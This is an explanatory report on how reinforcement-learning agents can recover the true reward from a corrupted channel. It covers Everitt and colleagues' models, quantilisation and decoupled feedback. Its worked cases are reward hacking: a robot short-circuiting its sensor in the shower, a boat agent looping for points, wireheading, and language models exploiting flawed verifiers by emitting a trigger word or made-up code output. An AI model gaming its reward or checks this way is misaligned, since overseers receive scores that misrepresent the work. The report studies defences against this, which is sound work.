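# How an agent can learn its true reward from richer feedback and self-reports

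## True reward, observed reward and the channel between them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers use the reward to express what they want. For example, a cleaning robot earns reward when the house is clean, and a language model earns it when its answer is right. The agent receives only a number, which reaches it through a channel such as a sensor, a scoring program or a person giving marks. If the channel is faulty, the number can misrepresent what the designers want, and an agent that learns well will learn the wrong behavior.

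The *true reward* expresses what the designers want, and the *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. *Reward corruption* is a systematic difference between the two, whatever its cause. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalises the problem of optimising the true reward, at least approximately, using reward data that may be corrupt. Researchers have proposed many kinds of extra information that might help. The agent can receive reports about situations other than its own, ask about actions it did not take, give up some reward to use a monitor, or study human choices and ratings. It can also use its own estimates and accounts of what it did.

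### A house robot as a decision process

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The sensor then shows the maximum reward for as long as the robot stands there.

The usual model of such a situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It starts from a set of *states*, each a full description of the situation at one moment. A very small house will do here, with three states: the robot is in the hall, at work in the kitchen, or standing in the shower. In each state the robot chooses an *action*, such as staying put or going to another room. A *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The word "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. Finally,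 a *reward function* attaches a number to each state. Let the hall be worth 0.1 per step and the kitchen 0.9. (Some authors attach rewards to actions or transitions instead, which makes little difference, since a larger set of states can absorb them.)

A *policy* is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. We compare policies by adding up the rewards each collects over time, usually with a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now, and a robot that stays in one state forever collects ten times that state's reward, because $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$. Staying in the kitchen therefore gives a total of 9, and staying in the hall gives 1. The best policy has the highest expected total, and in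 this house it sends the robot to the kitchen and keeps it there.

### The corruption function

Everitt and colleagues add one part to this model. They write true quantities with a dot and observed quantities with a hat, so $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward of state $s$ and $\hat R(s)$ the observed one. Between them stands a *corruption function* $C$, which takes the state and its true reward and returns what the agent sees:

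$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

An MDP with a true reward function and a corruption function is a *corrupt reward MDP*. In the robot's house it looks like this:

| State | True reward | What the channel does | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.1 | passes the value on unchanged | 0.1 |
| Kitchen, at work | 0.9 | passes the value on unchanged | 0.9 |
| Shower | 0 | turns any value into 1 | 1 |

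$C_s$ has a subscript because corruption depends on the state. The same sensor works in the kitchen and fails in the shower. Some corruption can be undone. If a sensor showed $1 - r$ instead of $r$, almost every reading would be wrong, but anyone who knew about the reversal could recover the true reward. In the shower, however, every true reward produces the same reading, so even an agent that knew the corruption function exactly could not learn the true reward there from the sensor.

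Replacing the true rewards in the model with the observed ones gives an ordinary MDP, which an ordinary learning algorithm can solve. In that MDP the shower is worth 10 and the kitchen 9, so the robot goes to the shower, which is optimal for the observed rewards but not for the true ones.

Everitt and colleagues simulated this case on a grid of tiles, using the same numbers as the table. An empty tile gave a reward of 0.1, a goal tile gave 0.9, and one corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, it averaged an observed reward of 0.923 per step and a true reward of 0.0085. With three more goal tiles, the average true reward rose only to 0.0092.

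### The boat race and the hijacked channel

In the best-known real case, every device worked and there was no short circuit. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and points out that this one changed which policy was best.

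The score counter worked as programmed, but the model still counts this case as reward corruption because it defines the true reward by what the designers intend. Everitt and colleagues let the true reward depend on the boat's final position or on its finishing time. Observed and true reward then agree on most routes, and the corruption function raises the observed reward on the loop in the lagoon. Nobody can find this corruption by inspecting the channel alone, because the identical game would have no corruption if its designers wanted a boat that hits targets.

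In a third case, the agent takes over the channel and sends itself the maximum reward, which the literature calls *wireheading*. Everitt and colleagues model it as a set of states in which the observed reward is very far from the true one. This model fits wireheading less well than it fits the shower example, because hijacking changes the channel, while their corruption function is fixed and a given state always distorts the reward in the same way. Adding whether the agent controls the channel to the state would restore the fit but make the model larger. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions can alter the corruption function itself. They also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, which a robot with a faulty camera would not.

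### Regret

An agent's score in observed reward cannot show how badly corruption has misled it, since the score comes through the same channel. Everitt and colleagues therefore measure performance by *regret*: how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy that knows the environment. Let $\dot G_t(\mu, \pi, s_0)$ be the expected sum of true rewards up to time $t$ when policy $\pi$ starts from state $s_0$ in environment $\mu$. Then

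$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi, s_0, t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu, \pi', s_0) - \dot G_t(\mu, \pi, s_0).$$

This sum has no discount. Suppose the robot starts in the hall and then spends 100 steps in the shower. Its true reward is 0.1, against 90.1 for a robot that went to the kitchen, so its regret is 90 and grows by 0.9 with every further step. Yet its observed reward is 10 higher than the other robot's. If an agent learned the true reward after some early mistakes, its total regret would stop growing, and its average regret per step would shrink towards zero.

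The agent does not know which environment it faces. It knows at most a class of possible environments with different transitions, true rewards and corruption functions. A policy's *worst-case regret* is its largest regret in any environment in that class. This is a strict standard, so a robot that always avoids showers has high worst-case regret if the class includes a house whose owners want it in the shower.

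### What the data can settle

Whether an agent can reach low regret depends first on its data. A reward function is *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited amounts of that data would determine it, either exactly or up to differences that do not change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this by treating a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into observations. If the true reward function is $R^*$, unlimited data reveal only $f(R^*)$, so every reward function $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$ remains a candidate. The candidates that fit the feedback received so far make up the *feasible set*. The ambiguity does harm when two candidates require different behaviour, but even a large feasible set can be harmless. For example, doubling every reward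 in the robot's house changes no decision, so the robot does not need to tell the doubled rewards from the originals.

When the reward channel is corrupt, observations depend on the channel as well as on the true reward, which can create harmful ambiguity. Suppose a robot tours the house and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.9 and 1. These readings fit equally well whether the shower is worthless and the sensor breaks there, or the sensor works and the shower is the best place to be. Further tours will produce the same three readings, so the robot can learn the observed reward completely but can't determine the true reward from it. Everitt and colleagues extend this ambiguity into a general impossibility theorem.

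How much data the agent needs is a separate question from whether the true reward is identifiable. Suppose the kitchen sensor is noisy but unbiased, with readings that scatter around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single reading shows little, but the average of 900 readings has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is small enough to distinguish the kitchen from the hall easily. The kitchen's reward is identifiable, so the agent only needs enough readings to estimate it. More readings would not determine the shower's true reward.

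An agent can also have the right data and use them wrongly. Everitt and colleagues describe two idealised agents that hold the same beliefs about which environment they are in. One picks the policy with the highest expected observed reward, the other the policy with the highest expected true reward. If the owner comes into the kitchen and explains that nobody wants a robot in the shower, and both agents believe it, the agent that maximises true reward stays in the kitchen. The other still goes to the shower, because the observed reward there is as high as before. Better information about the true reward does not change its behaviour. Aiming at the true reward also does not help an agent that cannot distinguish the candidates from its data.

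### Noise and corruption

Most reinforcement learning methods already allow for *noise*, random error that varies between readings. The scatter in the kitchen readings is an example, and averaging removes it. But in the shower all 900 readings are 1, so repetition only makes the robot more certain of a false value.

Noise need not even be centred on the right value for a learner to cope with it. The clearest illustration comes from language models, which developers now often train on problems where a program, the verifier, marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in such verifiers. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho^-$, regardless of anything else about the answer. The average observed reward for an answer with true reward $r^*$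 is then

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

If a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and right ones earn 0.8. Right answers still earn more, so training pushes towards them, but only 70 percent as strongly as it would without errors. Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing the result by 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this correction at these rates, and training with it did nearly as well as training on error-free rewards.

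The formula fails once the errors depend on some property of the answer that the model can learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models on sums with decimal numbers, where the right answer is always available, and added different kinds of errors to the verifier. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's performance stalled at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi put its final success rate at 0.6 percent, against 85.6 percent with a clean verifier.

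The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. They then changed it to accept near misses on one side only. The second verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it went worse. It also mattered whether the verifier wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected answers. When it rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and then caught up. These faults were planted in a simple task, and real verifiers have several faults at once. Random noise can also do serious harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one model's performance fell only slightly when rewards were flipped on 40 percent of questions, while another model collapsed at 30 percent.

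Statisticians sometimes use "corruption" in another sense. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), each reading has a fixed chance of being replaced by an arbitrary value. If that chance is small, most readings in every state are good, and more visits still help. In this report, corruption means an error that depends on the situation, as in the shower example.

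### Reports that nothing else checks

The shower misleads the robot because the robot can observe the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so no other reading can contradict the one it gets there. Everitt and colleagues call such a state *self-observing*. The obvious remedy is *decoupled feedback*, which is feedback about a state or action other than the present one. For example, the robot could ask somebody how good showering is while it is in the kitchen.

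Self-reports raise a similar problem. If a designer trains on users' satisfaction ratings, a user who always gives top marks out of politeness affects the data exactly as the short circuit does. Similarly, a developer who asks a language model whether it followed its instructions learns something only if a model that broke them would have answered differently.

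## Why the received reward alone does not reveal the true reward

The robot that toured the house read rewards of 0.1 in the hall, 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and two explanations fitted them. Everitt and colleagues prove that every environment has this ambiguity if nothing restricts how the reward can be corrupted. They call the result a no-free-lunch theorem, after older theorems of that name about optimisation.

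### The mirrored house

The proof pairs each environment $\mu$ with a mirrored one, $\mu^-$. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both environments have the same states, actions and transitions. Only the true reward and the corruption function differ:

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x).$$

The mirrored corruption function turns each reward back to its original value and then distorts it as before. The observed reward is therefore the same in both environments:

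$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))\big) = C_s(\dot R(s)) = \hat R(s).$$

For the robot's house, this gives:

| State | Observed reward in both houses | True reward in the original | True reward in the mirrored house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the mirrored house, the sensor is right in the shower and wrong in the other two rooms. An agent chooses its actions based on the states and observed rewards in its history, and these have the same probabilities in both houses. So it behaves the same way in both, no matter how it learns or how long it runs.

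The rest of the proof is arithmetic. Suppose a policy collects an expected true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in $\mu$. Each step is worth 1 minus as much in $\mu^-$, so there the policy collects $t - G$. Let $M$ be the most that any policy can collect in $\mu$, and $m$ the least. The policy that does worst in $\mu$ does best in $\mu^-$, where it collects $t - m$. The two regrets of our policy are then

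$$M - G \ \text{ in } \mu, \qquad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m \ \text{ in } \mu^-.$$

They add up to $M - m$, whatever the policy, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. But $M - m$ is also the largest regret that any policy can have in $\mu$. Choosing the environment where this number is greatest gives the theorem. For every policy $\pi$ and a class $\mathcal M$ that contains all reward and corruption functions,

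$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \check\pi, s_0, t).$$

So the best learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. If we ignore the steps spent walking between rooms, a robot that stays in the kitchen loses nothing in the original house and 0.9 per step in the mirrored one. Those losses are swapped if it stays in the shower, and they are 0.8 and 0.1 if it stays in the hall. Each pair adds up to 0.9, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 0.45 per step. The robot can achieve 0.45 in both houses by dividing its time equally between the kitchen and the shower.

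Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since a class with every possible corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. It is fair to rule out a sensor that works in the shower and fails everywhere else because nobody would build one, but doing so relies on knowledge about sensors and houses that the robot did not get from its readings. The designers have to supply such knowledge, and the practical question is how much is enough.

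### A limit on the number of corrupt states

Knowing that corruption is rare would not be enough for the robot to identify the true reward. If it knew that at most one room was corrupt, it could rule out the mirrored house, which has two corrupt rooms. But it still could not tell the original house, which has one, from a third house where the sensor is right in every room and the shower really is worth 1. These two houses call for opposite behaviour.

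Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers guarantee some states are safe, for example those in the laboratory where they built the agent, and that at most $q$ of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. They reject the alternative assumption that the observed reward is always within some small distance of the true one, because the shower, the boat race and wireheading all violate it.

A limit on corrupt states is not enough, even with three other assumptions that make the task easier. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state. Good states are also common: for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states has a reward below $\delta$, so at least half of the risky states have a reward of 0.5 or more. This excludes environments with a single good state that corruption has hidden.

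Even so, the agent can fail almost completely. Take six risky states with observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and let the agent go directly to any of them. In one environment all these rewards are correct. In another, states 1 and 6 are corrupt and their true rewards are swapped, so state 6 is worth 1/6 and state 1 is worth 1. Both environments satisfy every assumption if the limit is two corrupt states. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to state 6 and stays there, and in the second environment this costs it 5/6 per step forever. With more states the loss approaches the maximum of 1:

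$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac1t\, \text{Reg}(\mathcal M, \pi, s_0, t) = 1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|}.$$

Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is the same for a Bayesian agent that aims at the true reward, like the one that stayed in the kitchen. This agent treats observed rewards only as evidence, using them to update its probabilities for the possible environments. Once it has seen every state, it settles on the one that looks best given its beliefs. But the class contains another environment with identical observed rewards in which that state has the lowest true reward and another state has a true reward of 1. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it chooses the same state in both. The proof requires only that the agent's initial beliefs eventually lead it to favour one state over all others, which is true of almost all initial beliefs.

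This result is about the worst case. If swapped rewards are rare and the agent's initial beliefs reflect that, the agent will do well on average. But if those beliefs are wrong, experience will not correct them.

This happens because all these states are self-observing. The reading of 1 for state 6 comes only from state 6, and the reading of 1/6 for state 1 comes only from state 1. Every state in standard reinforcement learning is like this, so knowing that at most two states are corrupt does not help the agent identify them. That knowledge becomes useful if the agent gets reports about each state from many states, because the correct reports can then outnumber the corrupt ones. Without such reports, the agent needs to know something about the form of the corruption.

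### Correcting noise with known error rates

The easiest form to handle is random error at a known rate. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, undo it on average by subtraction and division, as in the earlier verifier example. If the channel flips rewards of 0 and 1 with probability 0.2, subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6 turns an observed 1 into 1.33 and an observed 0 into −0.33. For a true 1 and a true 0, the corrected rewards then average

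$$0.8 \times 1.33 + 0.2 \times (-0.33) = 1, \qquad 0.2 \times 1.33 + 0.8 \times (-0.33) = 0.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with the corrected rewards converges to the best policy, even though no single corrected reward equals the true one. If there are more than two reward levels, they build a matrix of the probabilities that each true level appears as each observed level, and use its inverse in the same way.

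This method does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because it assumes the agent knows something about the flip rate, and the theorem does not. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on 80 percent of its visits to a state. The true reward could be 1 with a flip rate of 0.2, or 0 with a flip rate of 0.8, which is the mirrored environment again. The agent can rule out one of these if it knows the flip rate, or even just that the rate is below one half.

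The correction requires more data because the corrected rewards vary more than the true ones. With error rates $e_+$ and $e_-$ for the two kinds of flip, the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to $1/(1 - e_+ - e_-)^2$. This factor is about 2.8 when both rates are 0.2 and 100 when both are 0.45. When both are 0.5, it is undefined because the observed reward carries no information about the true one.

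When the error rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues have the agent estimate them. It collects many rewards for each state and action, takes the most common value as the true one, and counts how often the others differ. They tested this on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, and randomly turned rewards of +1 into −1. At a high noise level, a neural-network version of Q-learning scored 17.2 when trained on the noisy rewards. With corrected rewards, it scored 185.8 when it knew the rates and 189.3 when it estimated them. The estimate works only if the true reward for a state and action never varies. It would also fail in the shower, where every reading is 1, because the agent would take 1 as the true reward and conclude that the sensor makes no errors.

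GRPO, a common method for training language models, has the model answer each question several times, then rescales the rewards within each group of answers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The rescaling cancels any earlier subtraction or division, so a correction made before it has no effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* avoids this by passing the corrected values directly to the training update. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a correction that is exact for a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and approximate for GRPO itself.

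The correction tolerates some inaccuracy in the estimated error rates. In tests with inaccurate estimates, overestimates did more damage than underestimates because they make the divisor smaller. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also reports a test of a verifier that rejected 5 percent of right answers in some formats and 45 percent in others. The model trained with the correction solved 31.2 percent of problems across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 17.6 percent for the model trained without it. However, this verifier accepted wrong answers at the same 20 percent rate in every format, so the model had no phrase or format to exploit. Gupta and Joshi find that researchers have tested most remedies of this kind against only one type of error.

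A different approach allows any form of corruption but assumes a limit on how often it occurs during training. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) proves that with $C$ corruptions, regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $C\sqrt{T}$ for large $T$. If $C$ is fixed, the average regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. But a robot that showers every round gets a corrupted reward every round, so $C$ grows as fast as $T$ and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

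### Corruption that stands out from its surroundings

Designers can still detect permanent corruption in some cases if they know how the true reward varies from state to state. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states have similar true rewards. The designers provide a distance $d(x, y)$ between states, and the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. The observed rewards of corrupt states break this rule, and each corrupt state breaks it more than any clean state does.

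For each state, the detection method counts how many other states it conflicts with, meaning that their observed rewards differ by more than the allowed limit. (A variant adds up the amounts by which the differences exceed the limit.) The method then goes through the states from the highest count to the lowest, marking each one as corrupt if it conflicts with any unmarked state, and stops at the first state that doesn't. Under the assumptions, all corrupt states come first in this order. Once they are all marked, the remaining clean states have no conflicts with each other, so the method marks exactly the corrupt ones.

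For the states it has marked, the agent replaces the reading with the lowest value that the clean states allow:

$$\max_{y \text{ clean}} \big( \dot R(y) - d(x, y) \big).$$

One test environment is a grid of 25 cells, where the true reward falls from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges. Two corner cells show 11 instead of 6. One of these corners is next to cells showing 7 and 6, and the rewards of adjacent cells should differ by at most 1. The lowest reward for this corner that is consistent with the clean cells is 6, which happens to be its true reward.

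An agent that learned from the corrupt rewards earned a true reward of 48 per episode in this grid. With detection it earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000. Mancuso and colleagues can guarantee the best policy only if some best policy avoids all corrupt states. The agent still earned 64 in a second grid where every best route crossed a corrupt cell, but it needed about twice the data.

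These grids suited the method, because the true reward changed by no more than 1 from cell to cell. Everitt and colleagues' gridworld is harder, because an agent stepping from an empty tile gains 0.8 on a goal tile and 0.9 on the corrupt one. To flag the corrupt tile but not the goals, the designers would have to set the distance between neighbouring tiles somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9, which means knowing the true rewards quite precisely in advance. The method would also miss a large corrupt region where the observed reward rises gradually.

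### Choosing at random among high-reward states

Some protection is possible without finding the corrupt states. *Quantilisation*, which Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor (2016), makes the agent choose at random among good options instead of taking the best one. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least some threshold $\delta$, and stays there.

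The guarantee uses the same assumptions under which the Bayesian agent failed. Let $p = q/|\mathcal S|$ be the largest possible share of corrupt states. Because good states are plentiful, at least a share $1 - \delta$ of all states is on the list. At most a share $p$ of all states is corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most $p/(1-\delta)$. In the worst case such a state is worth nothing, while any other state on the list is worth at least $\delta$. The average true reward per step is therefore at least

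$$\delta \left(1 - \frac{p}{1 - \delta}\right).$$

A higher threshold means better states but a shorter list, in which the corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt p$, which gives an average regret of at most

$$1 - (1 - \sqrt p)^2.$$

The quantiliser's maximum loss per step is about 0.06 if 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1 percent are, and 0.53 if 10 percent are. In a version of the earlier example with 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, the reward-maximising and Bayesian agents can lose 0.999 per step, while the quantiliser loses at most 0.09.

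Randomising helps because the corrupt states in these examples are exactly the ones that a maximising agent seeks out. If corrupt states were scattered at random, randomising would achieve nothing. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or states. Many algorithms already take a random action now and then, but if one action leads to a good state and a hundred others all lead to the same corrupt one, a random action almost always ends in the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two *states*, so it picks the good one half the time.

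Everitt and colleagues concede that an agent usually cannot stay in one state and keep collecting a high reward, so they give a more general version in which the agent chooses among policies. It picks among high-scoring policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states, because otherwise a thousand such policies might all get their reward from the same corrupt state. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling between good states, and this version needs too much data and computation to be practical. They expect the idea to suit the boat race, where giving up about 20 percent of the observed score would probably let the agent choose among many winning routes.

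### The gridworld results

Everitt and colleagues also tried quantilisation in the gridworld where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile, again with 100 runs of a million steps. The grid has 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile and one, two or four goal tiles. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated rewards, did only slightly better than plain Q-learning. The table gives average true rewards, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilisers. The last row gives the calculated average for choosing with equal probability among all tiles above the threshold.

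| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.0085 | 0.031 | 0.0092 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Fair choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

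The quantiliser earned more true reward than Q-learning in every case, but its results varied widely because it chooses one tile and stays there. A run tends to end either on a goal worth 0.9 or on the corrupt tile, which is worth nothing. Designers who can run the agent only once therefore risk getting no true reward.

With two or four goals, the results are close to the calculated values. With one goal, they fall well below those values at the two higher thresholds. All three thresholds admit the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, so the threshold should make no difference. Everitt and colleagues report this gap but do not explain it. The regret bound does not apply to any of these grids, because most tiles are worth only 0.1 and good states are not plentiful.

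A related problem arises when a language model writes $N$ answers and a second model, trained to score answers, picks the one it scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the risk to scores that are accurate only for typical answers. With more answers to choose from, the highest score is more likely to belong to an unusual answer that the scorer overrates. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty that is larger for more unusual answers. Like quantilisation, this gives up some observed reward for safety, but it assumes that the errors lie in unusual answers. The verifier experiments of Egashira and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. Training collapsed when the verifier rewarded a phrase that tended to appear in wrong answers. The phrase was already common in the model's answers, so a penalty on unusual answers would not have caught the error.

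## Checking one state's reward from other states

Quantilisation limits the damage from corrupt states without finding them. An agent can do better if it receives reports about each state in several places. Everitt and colleagues extend their model to cover such decoupled feedback. When the agent is in state $s$, it receives a pair

$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s') \rangle.$$

Here $s'$ is a randomly chosen state, which may be $s$ itself, and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reward the agent observes for $s'$ while in $s$. If the agent cannot observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$, the second entry is blank. The model therefore has a separate observed reward function for each state the agent can be in.

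Suppose someone in the robot's house answers questions about every room correctly. The answers pass through the robot's sensor, and in the shower the short circuit turns every number into 1. The robot then sees these values:

| Where the robot is | Report about the hall | Report about the kitchen | Report about the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

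Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the robot only the values 0.1, 0.9 and 1 on the diagonal of this table. With all nine values, the robot can see that two of the three reports about the shower list the shower's reward as 0.

An *observation graph* shows which reports are available. It has a dot for each state and an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ if the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has a single arrow to itself, so every state is self-observing. The house above has nine arrows because each of its three rooms has an arrow to every room, including itself. The arrows into a state show from which states the agent can check that state's reward.

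In this model, a state is corrupt if any report the agent receives there is wrong, whichever state the report is about. The shower is corrupt because the robot's sensor fails there, which also spoils the reports it receives there about the kitchen.

Decoupled feedback still needs some limit on corruption. Everitt and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch theorem still applies, because an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way. They therefore adapt their earlier assumption to require that all reports received in safe states are correct and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt.

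### Two states, at most one of them corrupt

Their smallest example has two states, each worth either 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. In both states it receives the same reports: state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. There are four candidates for the true rewards, and each requires certain states to be corrupt:

| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states if each state reports on both | Corrupt states if each reports only on itself |
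|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 0 and 0 | both | state 2 |
| 1 and 1 | both | state 1 |
| 1 and 0 | both | both |

With cross-reports, only the first candidate is possible, so the agent knows the true reward. With self-reports, it can rule out only the last candidate, and three remain.

The agent succeeds here because the two states agree. If reports in state 1 gave the rewards as 0 and 1, and reports in state 2 gave them as 1 and 0, the agent would know that exactly one state was corrupt but not which one. Whichever state it chose, it might lose 1 per step forever. A guarantee that holds for all possible reports requires more observers.

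### The learnability theorem

Let $S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ be the set of states from which the agent can observe the reward of $s'$. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state $s'$, at least one of two conditions holds:

- $S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ contains a safe state, or
- $|S^{\text{obs}}_{s'}| > 2q$.

The environment must also have finitely many states and no traps, so that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

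The first condition works because the agent can believe the report it receives in the safe state. The second works because the agent can take a majority vote. There are more than $2q$ observing states and at most $q$ are corrupt, so most are clean and report the true reward. The agent then needs a report for every available pair of observing state and observed state. It can collect these by wandering at random, because without traps it will reach every state again and again.

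If at most two states are corrupt, five observers are always enough, because at least three of them, a majority, are clean. Four observers can tie, as when the robot hears in two rooms that the shower is worth 0 and in two others that it is worth 1. Either pair could be the corrupt one, and visiting the rooms again will produce the same four reports.

A tie occurs only if the corrupt states report the same wrong value. If two clean rooms reported 0 and two corrupt rooms reported 1 and 0.7, the robot could infer that the true reward is 0, because a true reward of 1 or 0.7 would mean that three rooms were corrupt. Any value received in more than $q$ states must be right, since at least one of those states is clean. Two matching reports were therefore enough in the two-state example, even though two observers do not meet the theorem's condition. But identical wrong values are a realistic danger,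 because a short circuit that always produces the maximum reward gives the same false reading wherever it occurs.

In the robot's house, every room has three observers, which is enough to learn the room's true reward if at most one room is corrupt. The robot concludes that the shower is worth 0 and goes to the kitchen. The same limit of one corrupt room did not help when each room reported only on itself.

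Everitt and colleagues add that slightly weaker conditions would suffice if the agent identified and ignored corrupt states. For example, let $q = 2$, and suppose the robot knows from a safe state that the hall is worth 0.1. If it sees a value of 1 for the hall while in the shower, it knows the shower is corrupt and can discard everything else it saw there. At most one of the other states can be corrupt, so observations from three of them are enough to determine any remaining reward.

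### How long learning takes

The proof also limits the expected learning time. The *diameter* $D$ of an environment is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, using the fastest policy. For an agent that wanders at random, the expected time to learn all the rewards is at most

$$4 D\, |\mathcal A|^{2D}\, |\mathcal S|^3,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states. With 5 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 2, this is 16,000 steps.

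The calculation starts with the time to visit one particular state. Some policy gets there in 2 steps or fewer on average, so it arrives within 4 steps at least half the time. A random walker makes the same four choices with probability $1/2^4$, so every block of 4 steps has at least a 1 in 32 chance of success. A visit therefore takes at most 32 blocks on average, or 128 steps. On each visit, the agent receives a report about one of the five states at random, so it needs five visits on average to get a particular report, or at most 640 steps. Collecting all 25 reports therefore takes at most 16,000 steps on average.

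This bound is very loose. It adds the waiting times for the 25 reports as if the agent collected them one after another, when a single walk collects them all together. An agent that already knew the environment's layout would need only a few hundred steps. A more serious problem is the bound's exponential growth with the diameter, which arises because a random walker rarely follows a long route by chance. With a diameter of 10 and everything else the same, the bound is about 5.2 billion steps.

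### From learning the reward to low regret

An agent that knows the true reward may still not know how to obtain it. A second theorem shows that, under the same conditions, the Bayesian agent that aims at true reward has *sublinear regret*, meaning its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

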